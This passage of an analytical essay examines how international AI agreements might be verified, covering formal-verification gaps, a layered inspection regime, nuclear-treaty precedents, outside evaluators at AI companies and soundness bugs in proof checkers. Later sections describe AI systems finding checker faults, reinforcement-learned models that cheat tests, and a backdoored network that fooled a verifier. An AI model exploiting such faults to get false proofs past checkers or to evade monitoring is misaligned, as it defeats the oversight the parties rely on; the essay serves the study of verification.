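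Hatfield-Dodds makes a related case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users. He says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but argues that its advocates overclaim. He distinguishes four levels: the property that should always hold, the specification that describes what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. There is a gap between each level and the next. For example, a scheme to cap training at 10²⁵ operations might have the following gaps.

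| Gap | How the cap could fail |
|---|---|
| Property to specification | The specification limits each job, so the owner splits one training run into two jobs |
| Specification to implementation | The program that counts operations has a bug and returns to zero too early |
| Implementation to reality | A chip performs operations that it does not report, or the owner runs a different counting program |

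A formal proof of the counting program can close the gap in the middle row. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) makes the same distinction, saying that proofs of correctness provide assurance that the implementation matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

Guaranteed Safe AI adds a world model to account for the real world. Hatfield-Dodds answers that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to convince him that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not.

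Moving a problem can still be useful if it makes the problem easier to solve. Two rivals can examine a published model of a power grid and compare it with measurements, which they could not do with an unwritten assumption. This does not help much with Dickson's challenge, because the claim "the machine in that building is the one we modelled" is just as hard to check from abroad after the parties write it into the world model.

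Hatfield-Dodds also describes a gap between the arithmetic in a proof and the arithmetic a computer does. Proofs about neural networks are easier if they treat the numbers in the network as real numbers, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that run large models do not always add in the same order, so a proof about exact sums may not hold for a model running on them.

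In the discussion below his post with Goldhaber, Omohundro replies that a proof can give an interval certain to contain the result, rather than predict the exact result. Another participant objects that for current language models the intervals would become too wide to be useful. Omohundro gives a simple example of this widening. If *x* is known only to lie between 0 and 1, a naive method puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods account for both terms being the same *x*, but for large neural networks Omohundro again relies on gatekeepers instead.

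Hatfield-Dodds also objects to replacing AI with verified software because such software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, a state that kept an agreement by using only verified systems would give up some capability that a cheating state would keep, so deterring cheating would require a higher probability of detection.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

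Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware in his later comment on Ammann's post. He complained that advocates talk about closed and well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but switch to the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He admitted that the two arguments often come from different people.

He also said that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This is unfair to Ammann, whose guarantees hold only relative to a world model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But a reader who takes "guaranteed" at face value could easily make the same mistake.

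Goldhaber, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was the commenter who thought "vaporware" unfair, though he agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. He had already made a bet with Hatfield-Dodds about one possible demonstration, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it, which was among the projects he and Omohundro had listed. Hatfield-Dodds called this project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that he was not into betting and had argued only that such projects should happen. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

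Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has designed a lock, formally proved that it cannot be picked mechanically, and made at least three matching copies. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and anyone who wants to try picking the lock must be able to study the design in advance. If such a lock exists, the bet runs for another year. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts by the end of 2027 and failed, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity. They did not settle exactly what counts as picking. A moderator of the forum LessWrong agreed to arbitrate and expected to follow a majority vote of the team that runs the site.

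If we ignore the outcomes that send money to charity, Goldhaber breaks even when his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. By April 2025 he had lowered his estimate of that chance to below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start in the preceding six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work.

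Goldhaber estimates that he will most likely lose because nobody builds the lock in time. That would support the charge that the agenda lacks demonstrations, but it would not show that such a lock is impossible. If he won, it would be good evidence that a proof about a design can hold for physical copies of it, even when experts attack them. It would not answer Dickson's challenge, because the experts would have the lock in their hands and its makers would have no reason to give them a different one. To test that challenge, a manufacturer would have to try to pass off a pickable lock as the verified one, and a buyer would have to detect the fraud without handling the lock.

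As of July 2026, neither man had announced a settlement in the thread where they made the bet.

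## The case for certificates as one part of an inspection regime

Researchers who design verification for AI agreements accept that some inspection will be necessary. They would use proofs for the questions about declared systems that a calculation can settle, and leave the rest to inspectors, sensors, informants and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, sets out a detailed plan of this kind. It assumes that a state may be determined to cheat, and covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

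### Four things to check

Under such an agreement, each party would first declare its large collections of AI chips and what it uses them for. The inspecting party would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work happened as declared. For example, a model really came from the code and data that its owner named.
2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
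4. There are no large undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. A cheat might still stay just under the limit on two counts at once, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each at half the amount that matters.

Proof certificates are most useful for the second item, where they could show that a declared system meets its specification. A proof that a certain program and dataset produce certain weights would also help with the first. The third requires a record of everything the chips did, and somebody has to check that the record is complete. The fourth involves no declared system that a certificate could describe.

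### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle deal with all four items by itself, so using several layers would give the parties a backup if one failed.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip could keep a signed record of what it ran, which would expose a false declaration. It could also work only with a current licence, which would make it useless in a hidden data centre. This layer offers the closest view of the computation, but the inspecting party has to trust the companies that designed and made its rival's chips. Some chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions, and replacing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

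Network taps, the second layer, copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. Inspectors then look for traffic that the declared work does not explain. They don't have to trust the chips, but both sides have to trust the taps, and a host will suspect that they are used for spying. The strongest version requires redesigning hardware that manufacturers now package with the chips. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

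The third layer measures the chips from outside, for instance with power meters. If a data centre draws more power than its declared jobs need, or the jobs take suspiciously long, some chips may be doing something else. A separate, secured group of computers re-runs random pieces of the declared work to check whether the results match. Both sides must trust the meters and those computers, and several methods for interpreting the readings are unfinished.

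Such measurements are never exact. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which supply 900,000 chip-days over 90 days, and inspectors can account for their use to within 5%. The owner could hide 45,000 chip-days, the work of 500 chips over that period. That is well below the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, but with the same margin of error, the owner of a centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

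The other three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, staff could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly and report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. They might reveal any kind of breach, including a hidden data centre. The programme needs no new technology, but it works only if somebody who knows about the breach is willing to report it.

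The chance that someone reports a violation therefore depends heavily on how many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 76%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be about 10%. Baker and colleagues warn that this layer may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

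The fifth layer, interviews, is meant to get information from staff who do not intend to reveal any. Inspectors ask several people about the same events and look for inconsistencies. States could start doing this soon, but nobody knows how well accomplices would lie. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them.

The sixth layer is national intelligence, which includes spies, intercepted communications and hacking. It depends least on the cooperation of the suspected state, and major powers already have agencies for it. But other countries cannot easily check the evidence. A smaller state might have to trust the United States and China to expose each other's violations because each has an interest in doing so.

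Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. This is plausible for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so among the three layers that rely on people. A state that entrusted a violation to a few loyal, closely watched employees would weaken all three. The chip layer depends on the others, because licensing cannot stop hidden data centres until somebody finds the older chips that work without a licence. Human sources also protect the technical layers, since tampering with chips or meters takes accomplices who may talk.

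A failed check would often be ambiguous, so Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting party first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. This would reduce the damage from false alarms.

### How soon the methods could be ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated dozens of possible methods. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means it is politically intractable or technically very difficult. The times below are for designing a method and putting it into use.

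| Method | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Sensors that measure what chips are doing | High | 1–3 years |
| Re-running parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
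| Secure processors and enclosures added to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Provably safe AI | Medium | 3–15 years |

The last row, which covers the work of Dalrymple and colleagues, has the longest range in the table. The methods that could start within a year are mostly administrative.

These figures are rough. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments everywhere would act with the determination the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings. It is also hard to see how something that needs a year's work from 200 experts could take 15 years, even allowing for deployment. The order of the rows is probably more informative than the numbers.

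Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. One of their examples is limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, but chips that only answer users' questions mostly need to send out text. An agreement could therefore require operators to divide chips into small groups, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind.

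At two bytes per number, one set of corrections for a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. A link that carries one gigabit per second would need about 27 minutes to send it. If training required 100,000 such exchanges, the transfers alone would take about five years. The text of an answer takes up only a few kilobytes. This method needs no proof about the model and no access to its code, but Scher and Thiergart warn that training methods that exchange less data could defeat it.

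### Looking for undeclared data centres

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret data centre. The rival sends certificates for all its declared systems, and every one passes. The probability is still 20%, because a state with a secret data centre could have sent the same valid certificates as an honest one.

Now suppose that the state searches for the data centre by a method that would find it 30% of the time, and finds nothing. The probability falls to

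(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15.

Even this poor search provides more information about undeclared activity than any number of perfect certificates.

In the earlier game, a cheat picks the method with the lowest risk of detection, and that risk has to be at least 50% to deter cheating. If inspectors catch a false certificate 99.9% of the time but find a hidden site only 30% of the time, using a hidden site has an expected payoff of 3.8, compared with 3 for honesty, however good the certificate checks are. Baker and colleagues conclude more generally that a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

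A second way of finding hidden sites would help much more. If it also worked 30% of the time and was independent of the first, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is just enough for deterrence. If the cheat expected a decisive lead and the threshold was 75%, the parties would need four such methods in total. Adding methods would achieve little if they all tended to miss the same sites, so the overlap between the human layers is a serious problem.

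Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for buildings would be reliable. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Electricity use is a better clue, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. But a state could generate power secretly, and some aircraft carrier reactors produce that much. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years the same computation would need only about 32 megawatts. A cheating state could also divide the work among many smaller sites, though the computation would run more slowly.

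Baker and colleagues would rather track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and check later that it was still where its owner said. Chips already in use are harder to trace, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Baker and colleagues would inspect random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting anyone who owns only a small number.

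### What nuclear inspectors relied on

Dalrymple and colleagues cited nuclear treaties as evidence that verification makes agreements possible. The history supports that claim, but nuclear inspectors relied on counting, measuring and looking, and they had much easier things to count than AI inspectors would.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The two countries exchanged lists of missiles and bases, and inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors were also stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A total ban made checking easier, because finding even one banned missile would prove a breach. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing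 a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019.

Even a well-tested inspection system lasts only as long as the parties consent to it. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries verified compliance with satellites, regular data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The American State Department counted 328 inspections before they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension.

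The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It makes roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, comparing each state's records with its own measurements, and uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while the agency was checking the material Iraq had declared. The agency responded by developing an additional protocol, approved in 1997, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

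Iraq's secret nuclear programme is the closest precedent for a hidden data centre, but AI would probably be harder to inspect. Inspectors can detect traces of uranium in dust, whereas AI chips look like any other computers from a distance. Finding a chip also doesn't establish a violation, as finding a banned type of missile does, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work.

### Comparing warheads without revealing their design

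New START inspectors could count the objects on the front of a missile, but the host could cover them first. Confirming that an object is a real warhead is harder, because warhead designs are secret. The owner of a valuable AI model has the same difficulty proving something about it without revealing it.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). The two sides start with one warhead that both accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors chose it at random from a deployed missile. The host claims that a second object has the same design. A machine sends neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. These counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector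 to the same total.

For example, suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 700, 300 and 500 neutrons through to three detectors. The host loads the detectors with counts of 300, 700 and 500. The inspectors see three totals of about 1,000 and learn nothing about the design from them. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the second detector, that detector's total is about 1,150. Chance usually shifts a count of 1,000 by about 32, so an excess of 150 is strong evidence of a fake.

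The host might load the detectors to suit the fake instead. It therefore has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the genuine warhead and which with the other object. If one set suits the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of putting it behind the genuine warhead and exposing the fraud. After ten rounds with fresh sets, the host would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection.

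In 2016, Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico reported an experiment that used aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons struck them. The method could show whether two arrangements of cubes matched without revealing either one. The experiment showed that the physics works, but nobody was trying to defeat the method. Even a perfect version would need a genuine warhead for comparison, and it could not detect warheads in an undeclared store.

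Both sides must also trust the same detectors. The host fears that the detectors will record the secret design, while the inspectors fear that the host has altered them to show 1,000 for any object. Whichever side was last alone with a detector could have tampered with it. Bubble detectors reduce the problem because they have no electronics that could hide a program, but devices for inspecting AI chips would be full of electronics.

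In *Part III* of a series of reports for ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest how rivals might come to trust such a device, which would use a small secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and reports what the chip does. Two rival blocs could each build a processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. A cheat would then have to corrupt a processor made by the other side. The processors would still need a protective case, so each bloc might build one, with one case inside the other.

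They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance falls to 1%. The sample could help expose a large secret training project, which would need many altered devices. It would do little to prevent the theft of a model, which Aarne and Petrie say might take only one device.

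A certificate could also help two states agree on the program inside an inspection device, though people would still have to examine the device itself. Aarne and Petrie think that experts can verify the secure processor's software and logical design after somebody else has written them, but that protective cases are much less suited to formal verification.

Baker and colleagues propose dividing control in a similar way when inspectors need to test secret models. The inspecting party would supply and guard the computers. The host would guard the room around them and limit what could leave it, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail".

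### How AI companies are checked now

The checks that AI companies have recently agreed to are much simpler and rely mainly on people. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow development, and compared it to placing government supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access at any time.

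Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month, several companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and tell the public.

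Anthropic was the first of the two to announce details, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. It says that a team from the non-profit METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and will not see user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance.

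Like a zero-knowledge proof, this arrangement is supposed to let outsiders accept a claim without seeing the evidence, but it relies on people instead of mathematics. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluators. Gyges thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to deserve that trust, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accenture, another evaluator, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter.

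A customer that doubts METR can still learn something from METR's reports, but a rival government would have much less reason to rely on a non-profit that Anthropic chose and can dismiss. The evaluators may help establish that Anthropic's declared work is what Anthropic claims and follows its stated rules, the first two items on Baker and colleagues' list. But they cannot search for undeclared data centres in another country.

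OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord. But he says they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access and hopes OpenAI will treat them as a first step.

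A dispute at OpenAI in October bears on the whistleblower layer. The company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reproduce a CNBC report, says that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a whistleblower programme can start within a year, but whoever is right about the dismissals, such a programme could reveal very little if employees expect to lose their jobs for using it.

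## Whether the parties can trust the checker and the proved statement

Relying on an outside evaluator's report means trusting the evaluator. A certificate is supposed to require less trust, because the inspecting party can run the checker itself. But the checker has to reject false proofs even when a capable adversary writes them, and the statement it checks has to be the one the parties agreed on. Both conditions have failed in practice, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding faults in checkers.

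### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq).

Users of proof assistants rarely write out every logical step. They give commands such as "simplify this equation", and programs called tactics look for the steps. Tactics are complicated, and AI provers are even less predictable, but users of Lean and Rocq don't have to trust either. The proof assistant translates the resulting proof into a very simple core language, and a component called the kernel checks each step. As *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) points out, some other proof assistants rely on their tactics to take only correct steps.

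The kernel is the checker. If it has accepted "job 7 is on the list" and "every job on the list is under the cap", it will accept "job 7 is under the cap" as the next step. It will reject "the cluster is under the cap", because no rule derives that from those two lines.

A single mistake in the kernel can let anyone prove any statement, including a false one. If the kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, every other statement follows from it in standard logic. Programmers call such a mistake a soundness bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes these bugs as rare but real.

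Kernels differ in size. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro admired has 300 lines, and the core of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has about 400. The widely used checker drat-trim, which confirms that a logical formula has no solution, is a single file of roughly 1,500 lines. Lean's kernel has several thousand, partly because it does some calculations itself so that proofs don't have to spell them out. This makes the prover's job easier but gives an attacker more code to study. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers of Lean 4 then extended the kernel, mainly for speed, and introduced some soundness bugs.

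Lean can also export a proof for a different program to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* is a guide to writing such a program, so each party to an agreement could have its own. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page shows that one experimental checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs in a shared collection and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. A party using this checker would have raised a false alarm over the other two if a rival had submitted them.

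### A certificate for a queue circuit

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can produce proofs that a fixed checker accepts. One of its tasks is small enough to follow from start to finish.

The task concerns a queue, a circuit that holds items until another part of a chip is ready for them. The queue has four or five slots, and the version described here has four. The circuit records only the number of items, using four bits of memory. An empty queue is 0000, one item is 1000, two items are 1100, and a full queue is 1111. On each tick of the clock, the rest of the chip can send a request to add an item, a request to remove one, both or neither. The circuit ignores a request to add to a full queue or remove from an empty one, and changes nothing if both requests arrive together.

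An output called "bad" turns on if a 1 comes after a 0 in the circuit's record of the queue, as in 1011, because such a record doesn't correspond to any number of items. The specification requires "bad" to stay off for a fixed period of 20 to 23 ticks. The certificate therefore shows that the record stays valid for that period, which is not quite the same as showing that the queue never overflows. The circuit prevents overflow by rejecting new items when the record indicates that the queue is full.

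A program translates the circuit into a logical formula. For a period of 20 ticks, it is

Init(*s*₀) ∧ Trans(*s*₀, *i*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(*s*₁₉, *i*₁₉, *s*₂₀) ∧ (Bad(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(*s*₂₀)).

Here *s* stands for the four bits at a given tick and *i* for the requests. A solution to the formula would be a sequence of requests and bit values in which the queue starts empty, every tick follows the circuit's rules, and "bad" turns on at some point. A proof that the formula has no solution is therefore a proof that the circuit is safe for 20 ticks.

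With four combinations of requests per tick, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion. A certificate can avoid going through them by proving a series of small facts. Suppose it has already shown that the record has no gaps at tick 7, and now claims that at tick 8 the second bit cannot be 1 while the first is 0. The checker assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

- If the queue added an item, the first bit would be 1, but the checker has assumed that it is 0.
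- If the queue removed an item, every bit moved one place to the left. At tick 7 the second bit was then 0 and the third was 1, which is a gap.
- If the queue did neither, the bits stayed the same, so the gap was already there at tick 7.

All three cases are impossible, so the claim is true. The checker draws only forced conclusions and does not try out alternatives, so the proof needs a separate line for one of the cases. Three facts of this kind at each of 21 moments, 63 in all, rule out every way for "bad" to turn on. A proof found by an AI agent may look quite different, but the checker checks it the same way.

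The agent has ten minutes for the whole task and may use any software to find the proof. It submits one file of at most 16 megabytes, and a fixed version of drat-trim has up to 180 seconds to check it. The checker uses its own copy of the formula, which has a published fingerprint, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.

An accepted file proves nothing about the circuit after its first 20 ticks, which last 20 billionths of a second on a chip that runs at a billion ticks a second. A circuit with a hidden timer that corrupted the record after an hour would still pass.

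For this queue it is easy to do better, because the argument about ticks 7 and 8 works for any two successive ticks, so a record that starts without gaps will never have one. Shu and colleagues make this argument, but the certificate they ask for does not have to establish it. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes invariants as the usual way for a finite proof to cover an unlimited number of steps. Finding one for a large program is much harder, as Necula said of loops.

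The file also proves nothing about a real chip. Shu and colleagues assume that the translator, the fingerprints, the checker and the program that reads the circuit all work correctly. A fault in the translator could be especially misleading. If the translator required one bit to be both 0 and 1 at the start, the formula would have no solution whatever the circuit did, and every circuit would pass.

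### Faults in checkers

Before 2026, checkers had a good but imperfect record. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* quotes an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) reports that rewriting Mizar's checker line by line in Rust exposed four ways to prove a falsehood, which Mizar's developers have since closed. Mizar was close to a worst case because a small team maintained a large, old program whose source code was not public. These faults were all in the checkers themselves, so a false proof could have passed even if every assumption about the outside world was true.

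Discoveries of faults in Lean became much more frequent in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited another fault in the kernel. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more faults, all found with OpenAI's internal models. That makes at least five faults in eight weeks, four in the kernel and one in the software it runs on.

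More faults probably came to light that summer because AI systems were attacking Lean harder than people had, not because Lean had become less reliable. All three of the September faults required a deliberately constructed input, and The Lean Language Reference notes that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for developers who only check their own work. A rival is an untrusted source, so the low rate of bugs among honest users gives the parties little reassurance.

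Tegmark and Omohundro argued, correctly, that even a very intelligent AI cannot prove a falsehood. But an AI may be able to get a falsehood past the checker, and the inspecting party would not see the difference. An honest prover would hardly ever run into a fault in the checker by accident, but a dishonest one could search for it. A prover might also learn to search for such faults without anyone intending it. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an account of a bet on this subject, one of the bettors argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that pass a test, consistently produces models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs on purpose.

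Using a second checker reduces the risk of accepting a false proof but does not remove it. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the fault behind the Collatz "disproof". But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that nanoda had a different fault, and that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both. In September, nanoda also accepted one of the three new bogus proofs. A third checker, described in *Lean4Lean*, is believed not to have the fault that let nanoda accept it.

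Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable fault in any one checker. If the faults are unrelated and one proof can exploit them all, the attacker has a 1% chance of beating two checkers and a 0.1% chance of beating three. Adding checkers helps less if their programmers copied each other's designs or misunderstood the same rule.

The inspecting party can also write its own checker and keep the code secret, so that the other side cannot search it for faults. If this checker rejects a proof, the inspecting party can point to the step that failed, and both sides can examine that step. If the inspecting party keeps every certificate, it can check them all again whenever somebody repairs a checker. This may expose a false proof that passed earlier, whereas inspectors cannot go back to see a building as it was at an earlier date.

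The software around the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a picture of Lean 4.33.1 showing check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel.

Zero-knowledge certificates, which Ammann suggests for keeping models secret, depend on a longer chain of software. A developer writes the property as a program, a toolchain turns the program into equations, and the cryptographic proof is about the equations. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test that fed false data to four such toolchains and exposed 13 bugs. Seven could have let a dishonest prover pass off a false claim, and developers fixed six of those. In one case the toolchain left out some of the equations, so the certificate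 could be worthless even if the cryptography was sound, because a valid proof no longer covered the whole program.

Even a perfect checker relies on the logic it implements being free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this assumption cannot be eliminated. Kang and Kim argue that it is still worth accepting, because all proofs in a theory share this one assumption and logicians have studied it for a century. The parties have far more reason to worry about bugs than about a contradiction in the logic.

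### Faults around verified systems

Most of the faults found in thorough tests of verified software have been outside the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network or the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

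*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. The researchers generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of a program. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translation in its verified part. The errors they found in CompCert were in an unverified part that reads the source code and in the mathematical model of the processor, which did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into an instruction.

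*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a more recent and much larger test, with 105 million runs of a program verified in Lean. The test revealed no memory errors in the program's own code, but it revealed two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run.

The proofs removed the faults they were supposed to remove, which is good news for anyone who wants reliable software. The results are less reassuring for rivals, because the bugs in these systems were accidents, and a party that wanted to cheat could deliberately put one in the unverified code next to the proof. The inspecting party would have to examine that code with particular care, which it can do only if the owner gives it access.

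Tools that verify neural networks have failed in a way that an adversary could exploit. Many of them treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled out such errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), built a network with a backdoor that the verifier missed because both the network and the verifier rounded their numbers.

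The fault here lay partly in an assumption about the network and partly in the verifier's calculations. A certificate could fix the calculation problem, because a small checker could repeat the calculations exactly. The faulty assumption would remain until the proof covered the arithmetic that the network's hardware actually performs. Zombori and colleagues offered a simple defence against their attack, but expected other attacks to be possible.

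### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a flawless kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose a developer wants to certify that a cluster stayed under a cap on computation by proving that the remaining allowance, defined as the cap minus the number of operations used, is never negative. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is therefore true however many operations the cluster performs. Its proof takes one line, and the statement looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the convention.

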